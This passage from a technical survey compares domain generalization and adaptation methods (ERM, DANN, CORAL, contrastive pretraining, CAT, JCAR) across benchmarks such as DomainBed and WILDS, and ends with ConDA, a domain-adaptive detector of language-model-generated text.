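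Some published gains disappeared when methods were tuned equally. Representation self-challenging (RSC) scored 87.8% on PACS in its original paper but 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method, since replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average over five datasets by 3.7 points. Sicilia and colleagues' version of DANN beat ERM by about 2 points on PACS with a ResNet-18, which is less than the average gain ERM got from the larger network without any term for invariance.

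### Choosing settings without target data

Researchers normally choose settings, such as the reversal weight, by testing each candidate on held-out data that resemble the data the model will be used on. In domain generalization, no such data are available. Any rule for choosing settings therefore assumes something about how the target relates to the sources, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without such a rule is incomplete. They compared three rules, shown here with the average accuracy over all seven datasets. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

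| Data used to choose settings | Assumption | ERM | DANN | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from every source domain | The target resembles the sources | 66.6% | 66.1% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
| Each source domain in turn, left out of training | The target differs from the sources as they differ from one another | 63.2% | 63.4% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Labelled images from the target | None, but the data would not exist in practice | 68.7% | 67.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% |

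Selecting models with target labels, known as oracle selection, raised ERM's average by 2.1 points, more than twice CORAL's lead in the first row. If a researcher tuned a new method on the target and compared it with ERM's score from the first row, the method would appear to gain about 2 points even if it were identical to ERM.

On Colored MNIST, the effect is much larger. Colour is a useful shortcut in some domains and misleading in others, so validation on the source domains can favour a model that relies on colour. With source validation, ERM scored 51.5% and IRM 52.0%. With oracle selection, they scored 57.8% and 67.7%. IRM's lead of almost 10 points depends on labels from the test domain, which the model is not supposed to have seen.

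However, poor selection does not explain DANN's results. Most of the methods behave like ERM when the weight of their extra loss is close to zero, so a good selection rule should keep them from falling far behind. Yet DANN trailed ERM by 1.0 point with oracle selection and by 0.5 points with source validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that trying more than 20 combinations of settings made no significant difference.

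In the second row, CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points, an exception to their best-known claim that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. The rule used in that row gave lower averages for every method in the table, partly because each trial model trains on one fewer source domain.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes why validation on source images can be misleading. Models that scored well on held-out source images often did poorly on the target, probably because the validation images contained the same shortcuts as the training images. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had this problem, since new images from its two training hospitals still showed which hospital they came from.

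A reliable way to predict target accuracy from source data would solve the selection problem. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested whether Ben-David and colleagues' theory could predict the accuracy of a large number of ERM models on three datasets. The theory did not closely explain which models did well on new domains. Other measures, including the maximum mean discrepancy between feature distributions, predicted accuracy better. Such differences may therefore help to identify good models, but this does not establish that training a model to reduce them improves it.

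### Shifts between hospitals, cameras and regions

Most of DomainBed's datasets contain artificial shifts, such as a change from photographs to cartoons. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz admit, anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label some. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, for example between hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries or users of a website. It includes only shifts that clearly lower performance, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm.

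A lower score in a new domain may just mean that the domain is harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded plants are harder to count. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore tested two models on the same domains, after training only one of the models on some data from those domains. For land-use predictions from satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% for the model trained with that data and 32.3% for the other. For the tumour images in Camelyon17, they could only compare hospitals, and accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one.

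WILDS also sets aside labelled validation domains, such as a fourth hospital, that are not used for training or the final test. Researchers can choose settings on these domains, which is more realistic than relying on source validation or the oracle.

Koh and colleagues did not test DANN. They tested CORAL on nine datasets, and it beat ERM on only two. On Camelyon17, it lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 59.5%, although results varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. Its largest gain was on toxic online comments, where accuracy for the worst-performing demographic group rose from 56.0% to 65.6%. An ERM baseline that balanced the classes later reached 66.6% on the same task, so the gain may have had little to do with aligning features.

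CORAL had no target data in these tests. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, which made domain adaptation possible. They tuned each method separately on the validation domains and ran more than 600 experiments. The table includes all six datasets on which they tested DANN. They also used SwAV, a self-supervised contrastive method, to pretrain a network on the unlabelled images before ordinary training on the labelled ones. SwAV groups images into clusters and trains the network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster.

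| Dataset and new domain | Measure | ERM | CORAL | DANN | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| iWildCam, new cameras | F1, all species equal | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.0 |
| Satellite images, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 34.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| Wealth maps, new countries | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
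| Molecules, new structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | not tested |
| Amazon reviews, new users | Accuracy, 10th percentile of users | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | not tested |

DANN scored below ERM on all six datasets. The differences on iWildCam and the satellite images are smaller than the variation between runs, but those on the molecules and wealth maps are large. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause, because DANN beat ERM with the same code when Sagawa and colleagues adapted a model from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. DANN seems to help with that kind of shift but not with the shifts in these six datasets.

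Two methods in the Camelyon17 row worked better. Colour changes and other augmentations raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, presumably because they imitate differences in staining between hospitals. SwAV, which has no loss term for matching the domains, raised accuracy to 91.4% and greatly reduced the variation between runs. One proposed explanation is that augmented copies of the images connect the domains even when the features still reveal which domain an image came from. SwAV also scored higher on this dataset than Kutsuna's best supervised contrastive loss, but the comparison is rough because the networks and settings differed.

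SwAV did not help on every dataset. For iWildCam, the unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones. ERM trained with labels for these additional images reached an F1 of 44.0, compared with 32.2 for ordinary ERM, so the images contained useful information that none of the methods could extract without labels.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

DomainBed and WILDS date from when ResNet-50 was a standard image model. The newer results come from papers that propose their own methods, so they lack DomainBed's equal tuning across methods. However, their authors have no obvious stake in whether ERM or DANN does better.

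*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives averages over PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. With a ResNet-50, ERM scored 59.8% and DANN 52.2%. With DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer, ERM reached 61.9%, equal to the best of the listed ResNet-50 methods, but DeiT-S/16 did worse on Terra Incognita, with 42.0% against 47.2%. In the original DomainBed results, ERM also averaged 59.8% on the same four datasets, but DANN averaged 58.6%. Since only DANN's figure changed so much, its implementation or tuning probably accounts for most of the difference.

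DANN also did worse than ERM in all four image domains tested in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), where class sizes were uneven. ERM averaged 78.6%, DANN 75.2% and CORAL 79.6%. Theory predicts that full invariance does harm when class proportions are unequal. But DANN lost more on classes with many training examples (3.4 points) than on those with few (2.2 points), so its problem was not confined to rare classes.

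Repeating an experiment can change a score by more than the usual gap between methods. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM on Terra Incognita and got 49.0% accuracy, compared with 46.1% in DomainBed. In the same comparison, IB-ERM, which penalises the amount of information in the features, scored 50.3% when rerun, down from its published 56.4%. Its lead over ERM therefore fell from about 10 points to 1.3.

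Pretraining on very large and varied image collections has nearly solved some older benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier with ERM on features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the internet. Average accuracy on PACS was 95.0% with a small version of CLIP and 98.6% with a large one. They also gave the classifier information about the domain, which domain-invariant training tries to remove. This made no difference with the large CLIP network but raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 network. But CLIP's training data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so PACS no longer tests how a model copes with an unfamiliar style.

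In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the benefit of a new training objective depends on whether the network is frozen. With a frozen network, the objective improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets. When the whole ResNet-18 was fine-tuned and photographs were the held-out domain in PACS, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. ImageNet consists of photographs, so the pretrained network already handled that domain well, leaving less room for improvement than with drawn images.

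### Contrastive losses under outside tests

None of DomainBed's original fourteen methods uses a contrastive loss, so its main results do not test contrastive training. SelfReg, the best-known contrastive method for domain generalization, uses only positive pairs, so only the classification loss keeps the classes separate. SelfReg did no better than ERM in the blood-cell comparison by Li and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method.

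Cao, Liu and Chen, who also tested the standard supervised contrastive loss as a rival to their own method, found that it raised ERM's accuracy on OfficeHome by about one point. Gains of this size are close to CORAL's in DomainBed and much smaller than those reported in many papers that introduce a contrastive method.

### CAT: pulling target images towards source images

In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present CAT, an extra loss for existing adversarial methods. They argue that with powerful networks, the discriminator separates the domains too easily, and the reversed gradient is too weak to counter this. CAT therefore pulls the domains together directly.

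Each source image in a batch serves as an anchor. A memory bank holds the features of all target images, and the program finds the $K$ nearest to the anchor and the $K$ farthest from it. The loss for a batch of $N$ source images is

$$L_{\text{CAT}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{n\in C_i}\|z_i-z_n\|-\sum_{m\in D_i}\|z_i-z_m\|\Big),$$

where $C_i$ contains the nearest target images and $D_i$ the farthest. Minimizing it pulls the nearest images closer and pushes the farthest away. The formula resembles a triplet loss without a margin, and it uses no class labels. If the nearest target images belong to the wrong class, CAT pulls them further into the wrong cluster.

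On DomainNet, Chen and colleagues adapted a vision transformer between five image styles, giving 20 pairs of source and target. CAT raised DANN's average accuracy from 51.2% to 52.8%. It raised SDAT, which smooths adversarial training, from 48.7% to 51.4%, and SSRT, which includes safeguards against collapse, from 57.0% to 58.0%. Accuracy rose in 56 of the 60 combinations of method and pair, stayed the same in two and fell in two.

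On VisDA, they replaced CAT with a more direct way to align the features, the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| Base method on VisDA | Alone | With divergence | With CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 79.6% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| SDAT | 89.8% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| MIC | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% |

CAT did better than the divergence each time, but added less to stronger methods. Chen and colleagues did not test CAT without adversarial training, so they cannot show that the two losses help each other. They also varied the loss weight and the number of neighbours for MIC on VisDA, and the best accuracy in that search, 93.3%, is also their main result. If they chose the settings this way, target labels influenced the result, and MIC's gain of 0.5 points is small enough for that to matter.

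Their test of invariance shows that features can overlap in a t-SNE plot without being domain-invariant. They describe source and target images of the same class as fully overlapping in a plot of the VisDA features after training with CAT. They then trained a classifier to separate the domains using the same images. Adding CAT reduced the estimated divergence from 1.84 to 1.30 for SDAT and from 1.77 to 1.29 for MIC. An estimate of 1.30 corresponds to a 17.5% error, so the classifier still identified the domain more than 82% of the time.

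The main failures involved cars, buses and trucks. Many target photographs are street scenes with several kinds of vehicle, and CAT pulled some towards the wrong vehicle class. Using more neighbours helped up to $K=5$. Beyond that, images from other classes probably began to hurt performance.

### JCAR: contrastive and adversarial training before any labels

*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced JCAR, which trains in two stages. The first stage uses source and target images without class labels, and combines a self-supervised contrastive loss with a discriminator and gradient reversal. The second stage freezes the features and trains a classifier on the labelled source images. The target images therefore help shape the features through both losses, whereas in DANN they contribute only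 through the discriminator.

Jiao and colleagues prove a bound on the expected excess loss, meaning how much worse the resulting classifier is than the best possible one. Let $n$ be the number of unlabelled examples, $m$ the number of labelled ones, $p$ the number of values in each input and $d$ the number of features. If the ideal functions all have the same smoothness $\beta$, the bound has the form

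$$n^{-\beta/(2(\beta+p+d+2))}\log n\;+\;m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

apart from constant factors. The first term is the cost of learning the features, and the second is the cost of learning the classifier. The second depends on $d$ but not on the much larger $p$. With enough unlabelled data, the need for labels therefore depends only on the number of features and the smoothness.

For real images, the theorem requires an impossible amount of unlabelled data. The second term dominates once $n$ is at least $m$ raised to the power $2(\beta+p+d+2)/(2\beta+d)$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and JCAR uses 256 features on Office-31. With $\beta=1$, the power is about 1,169, so 1,000 labelled images would require roughly $10^{3507}$ unlabelled ones. Smoother functions would reduce this number, but $\beta$ would have to be in the tens of thousands to make it practical. The theorem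 separates the roles of labelled and unlabelled data, but it does not explain results on a few thousand images.

Transfer to the target rests on two assumptions about the features $z$:

$$p_S(z)=p_T(z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_S(y\mid z)=p_T(y\mid z).$$

If both conditions hold, every classifier has the same expected loss in both domains, so the best source classifier is also the best target classifier. Training against the discriminator is meant to satisfy the first condition, but the first stage does not enforce the second. Assuming the second condition removes the conditional-shift term from the bound of Zhao and colleagues. In their example with reversed labels, the first condition holds, but every target prediction can still be wrong. Together, the conditions also require equal class proportions in the two domains, which rules out label shift.

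The main experiments trained every network from scratch. Office-31 contains product pictures from Amazon and photographs from a webcam and a digital SLR camera.

| Source and target (Office-31) | ERM | DANN | JCAR with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | 10.1% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Amazon to SLR | 9.2% | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| SLR to Amazon | 6.1% | 7.2% | 10.5% |
| Webcam to Amazon | 6.0% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
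| SLR to webcam | 28.9% | 63.4% | 44.6% |
| Webcam to SLR | 31.3% | 67.5% | 51.4% |

JCAR led on four of the six transfers, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. It trailed DANN by 18.8 and 16.1 points on the other two, so DANN had the higher average, at about 29% against 25%. With a ResNet, JCAR scored below ordinary training (ERM) on all six transfers tested in OfficeHome. With a vision transformer, it beat ERM on four of the six Office-31 transfers and five of the six in OfficeHome.

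Most of these accuracies are too low for practical use. Office-31 has only 4,625 images, which is very few for training a network from scratch, and batches of eight images gave the contrastive loss few negatives. Jiao and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that one method is better.

With pretrained networks, an ordinary vision transformer beat the JCAR version in 24 of 25 comparisons. The exception was clip art in OfficeHome with three source domains, where JCAR scored 71.6% and the ordinary transformer 64.4%. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that JCAR's advantage lies mainly in training from scratch. They leave an ablation of the contrastive loss, the discriminator and the freezing of the features to future work. The results therefore do not show which component caused the gains, or whether the two losses complement each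 other.

Among the pretrained baselines, DANN beat ERM on all six DomainNet transfers, by 6.5 to 13.6 points, but the two were almost level on average across the six OfficeHome transfers. In DomainBed, where DANN had no images from the target style, it was 2.6 points behind ERM on DomainNet. Sagawa and colleagues also found that DANN helped on DomainNet when it had unlabelled target images. For changes of image style, whether adversarial alignment helps may therefore depend on access to target images, although on the WILDS datasets DANN did not beat ERM even with unlabelled target data.

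## Transfer without invariant features

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain how contrastive pretraining can transfer without matching the domains, as SwAV did on the tumour images. They train a network with a self-supervised contrastive loss on unlabelled source and target images, then train it to classify the labelled source images. The classifier works on the target even though the features still reveal each image's domain. In their explanation, transfer depends on which images the augmentations connect.

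### A graph of shared augmentations

Contrastive training uses drastic augmentations. A random crop may keep only 8% of an image, so a piece of a butterfly can resemble a piece of a clock, and removing the colour from a photograph can make it look more like a sketch. Shen and colleagues describe these overlaps as a graph in which each node is an image and the weight of a link is the probability of drawing its two images as altered copies of the same original. Contrastive training pulls linked images together, so a chain of links can bring two images closer even if they have no direct link.

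Their smallest example has four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photo. Only the sketches have labels, and the task is to classify the photos. For illustration, suppose that altering an image changes neither its class nor its style with probability 0.6, only its class with probability 0.2, only its style with probability 0.15, and both with probability 0.05. If one altered copy looks like the clock sketch, the other copy of the same original has these probabilities:

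| The other copy looks like | What differs | Symbol | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock sketch | Nothing | $\rho$ | 0.425 |
| The clock photo | Domain | $\alpha$ | 0.200 |
| The butterfly sketch | Class | $\beta$ | 0.255 |
| The butterfly photo | Both | $\gamma$ | 0.120 |

### Why the classifier carries over

The analysis uses a version of the contrastive loss that is easier to solve exactly:

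$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(x)^\top\phi(x'))^2\big].$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are altered copies of the same original, and $x'$ is an independent random image. The first term rewards similar features for linked images, and the second penalises similarity between random pairs. The loss is lowest when the dot products between features match the link probabilities as closely as the number of features allows.

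With four images, the link probabilities are a sum of four patterns, the eigenvectors of the graph. Each pattern has a strength, its eigenvalue.

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 1 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 0.36 |
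| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 0.25 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.09 |

A network with three features keeps the three strongest patterns and drops the mixed one. Each feature is the pattern's sign for that image times the square root of the pattern's strength. Apart from a possible rotation, the network maps the clock sketch to $(1, 0.6, 0.5)$, the butterfly sketch to $(1, 0.6, -0.5)$, the clock photo to $(1, -0.6, 0.5)$ and the butterfly photo to $(1, -0.6, -0.5)$.

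The two sketches differ only in the third number, so a linear classifier that separates them with the widest margin uses only that number. It also classifies both photos correctly. Yet a discriminator could identify the domain every time from the second number, and the clock sketch is farther from the clock photo (1.2) than from the butterfly sketch (1.0).

Shen and colleagues state the condition for this as

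$$\rho>\max(\alpha,\beta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min(\alpha,\beta)>\gamma .$$

Augmentation must be most likely to preserve both class and domain, and least likely to change both. The second part of this condition makes the mixed pattern the weakest, because the class pattern is stronger than the mixed one by $2(\alpha-\gamma)$ and the domain pattern by $2(\beta-\gamma)$.

Swapping $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ gives the clock sketch a stronger link to the butterfly photo than to the clock photo. The class pattern's strength falls to 0.09 and the network drops it. A classifier trained on the sketches then relies on the mixed pattern and misclassifies both photos, as in Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels. Contrastive pretraining avoids this reversal only if the augmentations link each sketch more strongly to the photo of its own class than to the photo of the other class.

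*Beyond Separability* (2022) proves that a modified linear classifier transfers under the weaker condition $\alpha>\gamma$. The four-image case shows why this can be enough. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the network drops the domain pattern and keeps the mixed one. The classifier then uses both the class and mixed patterns, which imply different labels for the photos, but the class pattern is stronger and determines the prediction.

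For larger datasets, Shen and colleagues assume a random graph in which the same four probabilities determine whether any two images are linked. With $r$ classes and $r+1$ features, their upper bound on the target error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of images per class and domain. The bound grows as $\gamma$ approaches the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They also prove that a linear classifier can identify the domain from the same features with an error that shrinks as $n$ grows. They call their model highly stylised, and real images don't form such a regular graph.

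### Comparison with DANN

Shen and colleagues also construct a case in which DANN can fail even with the same augmentations. The source has one labelled image of each class, and the target has three unlabelled images of each. The eight images form a ring of four pairs, each with one image from each class. Augmentation can turn an image only into its partner or an image from a neighbouring pair, so augmented source images can look like images in two of the target pairs but not the third, which is on the opposite side of the ring.

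DANN can swap the classes of the far pair without changing its classification loss or its discriminator's loss, which gives a target error of one third. Other solutions with the same DANN loss make no errors, and the proof doesn't determine which one training would find. Contrastive pretraining also uses the links among the target images, so the far pair gets the right classes through its neighbours if $\alpha > \beta+\gamma$.

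On real images, the comparison is closer. The table gives target accuracy, and "strong" refers to the augmentations used in contrastive pretraining. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the two domains contain different subtypes of the same classes, such as different species of ape.

| Data | ERM, strong | DANN, standard | DANN, strong | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs of styles | 37.7% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
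| Living-17 | 63.3% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 46.8% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

Stronger augmentations raised DANN's accuracy on DomainNet by more than 7 points and put it slightly ahead of contrastive pretraining. Contrastive pretraining won on the other three benchmarks. Its 20-point lead on CIFAR-10 is the least informative, because the contrastive network was a public release already pretrained on CIFAR images. In other respects the comparison favoured DANN and ERM, because Shen and colleagues chose the settings for those two methods using target test accuracy and trained them for nearly twice as many passes through the data.

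The table gives the error of classifiers trained to tell two groups of augmented images apart, as a measure of how separable the features were. Guessing would give an error of about 50%.

| Features | Different classes, same domain | Same class, different domains | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, DANN | 5.7% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| DomainNet, SwAV | 7.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Living-17, DANN | 3.4% | 18.0% | 3.4% |
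| Living-17, SwAV | 2.1% | 12.7% | 1.3% |

On DomainNet, the contrastive features made two domains almost as easy to tell apart as two classes, yet the source classifier transferred about as well as DANN's. Transfer therefore does not require invariant features, which is consistent with the Ben-David bound.

DANN's features made the domains harder to separate, and DANN was slightly more accurate on DomainNet, so the experiment doesn't show that removing domain information hurts. It also doesn't show how fully invariant features would perform, because DANN's features were far from invariant. A classifier could still use them to identify the domain of a DomainNet image about 86% of the time.

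### Tests of the connectivity explanation

Shen and colleagues estimated the link probabilities by training classifiers directly on the augmented images. Groups that are harder to separate overlap more, so the links between them should be stronger. On DomainNet, the error was 32.9% for different classes in one domain, 27.4% for the same class in different domains, and 25.1% when both differed. The condition held, but the last two errors were close. Classifiers based on CLIP needed less training data and gave a clearer ordering, with respective errors of 1.4%, 4.6% and 0.5%.

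They then predicted SwAV's target accuracy on the 12 DomainNet pairs, measured relative to the worst source for each target, with the formula

$$(\alpha/\gamma)^{14.9}\,(\beta/\gamma)^{2.7}.$$

The formula explained 78% of the variation, while formulas of the same kind fitted to the baselines explained an average of 21%. Twelve data points are few for a formula with two fitted exponents, but the difference suggests that connectivity matters specifically for contrastive training.

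Shen and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They trained a domain classifier on Living-17 and kept only the images whose domain it identified most confidently, which removed those most likely to connect the two domains. Pretraining on this subset gave target accuracy 4 to 16 points lower than pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

They also checked whether SwAV's features store class and domain in different directions. Linear classifiers for class and domain were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02. This would be expected by chance, though, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02. The similarity between class directions learned separately on the source and on the target is more informative. It was 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, well above chance but far from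 the perfect agreement in the four-image example.

### Connecting domains when the target is unseen

In this account, the graph includes the unlabelled target images, but domain generalization has no target images during training, so it cannot create links to them. For the text detector, articles by the sixth generator would not be in the graph, and replacing words with synonyms may change the text too little to link even the five known generators.

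Wei and colleagues address this problem with domain-connecting contrastive learning. They tested its components on OfficeHome with a ResNet-50 network, leaving out one image style at a time.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.6% |
| With self-supervised contrastive loss | 68.9% |
| With cross-domain positives and stronger augmentation | 71.8% |
| With anchoring to the pretrained network | 72.3% |
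| With cross-domain positives, stronger augmentation and anchoring | 72.9% |
| Full method, with a reconstruction loss | 73.5% |

The baseline outperforms ERM, which scored 67.6%. It matches SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over the course of training.

The self-supervised loss did almost all its damage on clip art, where accuracy fell from 57.7% to 51.4%. On the other three styles, accuracy changed by only 0.7 points in either direction. Wei and colleagues argue that this loss works when training can sample from the whole range of data, but that here training included only some of the domains. In that case, nothing links images of the same class in different styles unless their augmentations overlap.

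Cross-domain positives supply those links through the class labels. When Wei and colleagues allowed positives only from the anchor's own domain, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 70.4%, slightly below the baseline. Allowing positives only from other domains gave 71.9%. The links between domains therefore seem to account for the benefit, although these runs also used stronger colour changes.

In the four-image graph, such links can remove domain information. Suppose both sketches and photos have labels, and the clock sketch's positive is equally likely to be the clock photo or another copy of the sketch. Then $\rho=\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=\gamma=0$. The class pattern has a strength of 1 and the domain pattern a strength of 0, so the features keep only the class. A supervised contrastive loss with many cross-domain positives thus leads towards invariance, whereas the self-supervised loss can transfer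 without it.

Labels cannot link the source images to an unseen style, so Wei and colleagues also keep the new features close to those of the pretrained network, which already relate many kinds of images. Half the time, they use the pretrained network's features for an image as that image's positive.

To check that the pretrained features are well connected, Wei and colleagues linked any two images of the same class whose features were closer than a threshold, and found the smallest threshold that joined the whole class. They then subtracted the average distance between images from this threshold and divided by the standard deviation. Lower values mean better connection. On OfficeHome, the result was 0.49 for the pretrained network and 2.85 after ordinary training. A single isolated image can raise this measure considerably. They do not report it for networks trained with their own method,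 so they have not shown directly that anchoring restores connectivity.

Anchoring alone raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.3%, so most of the gain to 72.9% did not require cross-domain positives. The pretrained network also has to suit the network being trained. Anchoring a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50's features, instead of its own pretrained ones, cut the full method's accuracy from 67.5% to 62.6%. With a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, the full method's lead over another contrastive method grew from 1.9 to 9.3 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving what the network learned during pretraining.

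### How far the classes move

A more recent theory measures shift by the movement of each class's average features. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, write $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$ in the pretraining data, $\mu'_c$ for its mean in the new domain, and $\delta_c=\mu_c-\mu'_c$ for the shift. In their bound, the shift affects the loss through

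$$\phi(x)^\top(\delta_{c^+}-\delta_{c^-}),$$

where $c^+$ is the correct class and $c^-$ a wrong one. If no shift is longer than $\epsilon$, no feature vector is longer than $R$, and the slope of the loss is at most $L$, the effect is at most $2LR\epsilon$.

The formula agrees with the four-image example. Between sketches and photos, both classes move by 1.2 in the same direction, so $\delta_{c^+}-\delta_{c^-}$ is zero and the movement does no harm, because only movement of the classes relative to each other matters. The simpler limit $2LR\epsilon$ depends only on the size of the shifts, so it doesn't distinguish shared movement from relative movement.

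The published bound has two weaknesses. It subtracts the shift term, although a worst-case guarantee must add it and Alvandi and Rezaei interpret it as a penalty. The bound also describes a classifier built from the class means in the new domain, and calculating those means requires labels from that domain.

Alvandi and Rezaei applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the average length of the shifts grew. But strong corruption also destroys information about the class, so the correlation does not show that the shifts themselves caused the errors.

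### Adding predicted target labels

Some methods deliberately keep domain-specific features. *Making the Best of Both Worlds* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a vision transformer that produces two feature vectors for each image, one suited to the source and one to the target. Source labels train one classifier, and predicted target labels train the other. Within each set of features, a supervised contrastive loss pulls together images of the same class from both domains.

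Average accuracy on OfficeHome was 69.1% without adaptation and 74.6% with the two classifiers. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 76.2%, and then adding a penalty that kept each image's two vectors different raised it to 76.5%. Most of the gain came before any alignment, and the penalty added little.

Predicted labels can also improve ordinary contrastive pretraining. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) combined this pretraining with self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions on unlabelled target images. Across eight datasets, average target accuracy was 48.9% for ERM, 57.0% for self-training, 62.4% for contrastive pretraining and 67.6% for the combination. Without distribution shift, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy by only 0.8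 points.

To find out why, Garg and colleagues froze the features and trained one linear classifier with source labels and another with target labels. Contrastive pretraining raised the accuracy of the target-trained classifier by about 14 points, so it produced better features. But the source-trained classifier remained well behind on the same features, so transfer was less complete than in the four-image example. Self-training narrowed the gap mainly by improving the source-trained classifier, while the target-trained one changed little.

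Their theoretical model shows how leftover domain information can cause this gap. Each input contains a reliable signal, which predicts the class in both domains, and a shortcut, which predicts it perfectly in the source but is noise in the target. When random augmentations treat the signal and the shortcut alike, contrastive pretraining can strengthen the signal relative to the shortcut but does not remove the shortcut. A classifier trained on the source therefore still uses the shortcut and makes errors on the target. In this model, removing the shortcut would reduce these errors.

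Self-training can reduce the classifier's reliance on the shortcut, but only if enough of the initial predicted labels are correct. When the reliable signal is weak and self-training starts from an ordinary source classifier, the predicted labels mostly follow the shortcut, so further training reinforces the mistake and target accuracy ends up near 50%. When self-training starts from contrastive pretraining instead, it can reach almost perfect accuracy in the same model.

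## Detecting text from language models not seen in training

ConDA (2023) and EAGLE (2024), two related systems, used invariance training to detect text from new language models. Both combined a domain-alignment loss with a contrastive loss, and both studies tested the effect of removing either one.

### ConDA and unlabelled target text

Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *ConDA*, treated detection as domain adaptation. Their detector learns from labelled articles by people and one source generator, plus unlabelled articles by people and the target generator. It makes a copy of every article with some words replaced by synonyms, and RoBERTa turns the originals and copies into features. The objective is

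$$\frac{1-\lambda_1}{2}\big(L_{\text{class}}+L'_{\text{class}}\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\big(L^{S}_{\text{con}}+L^{T}_{\text{con}}\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{MMD}(S,T).$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ and $L'_{\text{class}}$ are the classification losses on the source articles and their copies. Each domain has its own self-supervised contrastive loss. ConDA aligns the domains by reducing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them, without using a discriminator. It measures this discrepancy after the projection head, but the classifier uses the features before the head, so the classifier may still receive domain information that the alignment has removed from the head's output.

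The study used six generators, which gives 30 pairs of source and target. Compared with RoBERTa trained on the source alone, ConDA raised F1 in 25 pairs, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. Average F1 rose from 59 to 79 out of 100. The largest gain was from 22 to 99, with GROVER as the source and CTRL as the target.

For three targets, there are enough results for the four-cell test. The table gives F1 averaged over the five possible sources.

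| Target | Neither | MMD only | Contrastive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 57.2 | 62.6 | 69.8 | 84.6 |
| FAIR (Facebook's model) | 41.2 | 44.2 | 39.8 | 54.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 74.4 | 85.4 | 65.0 | 86.6 |

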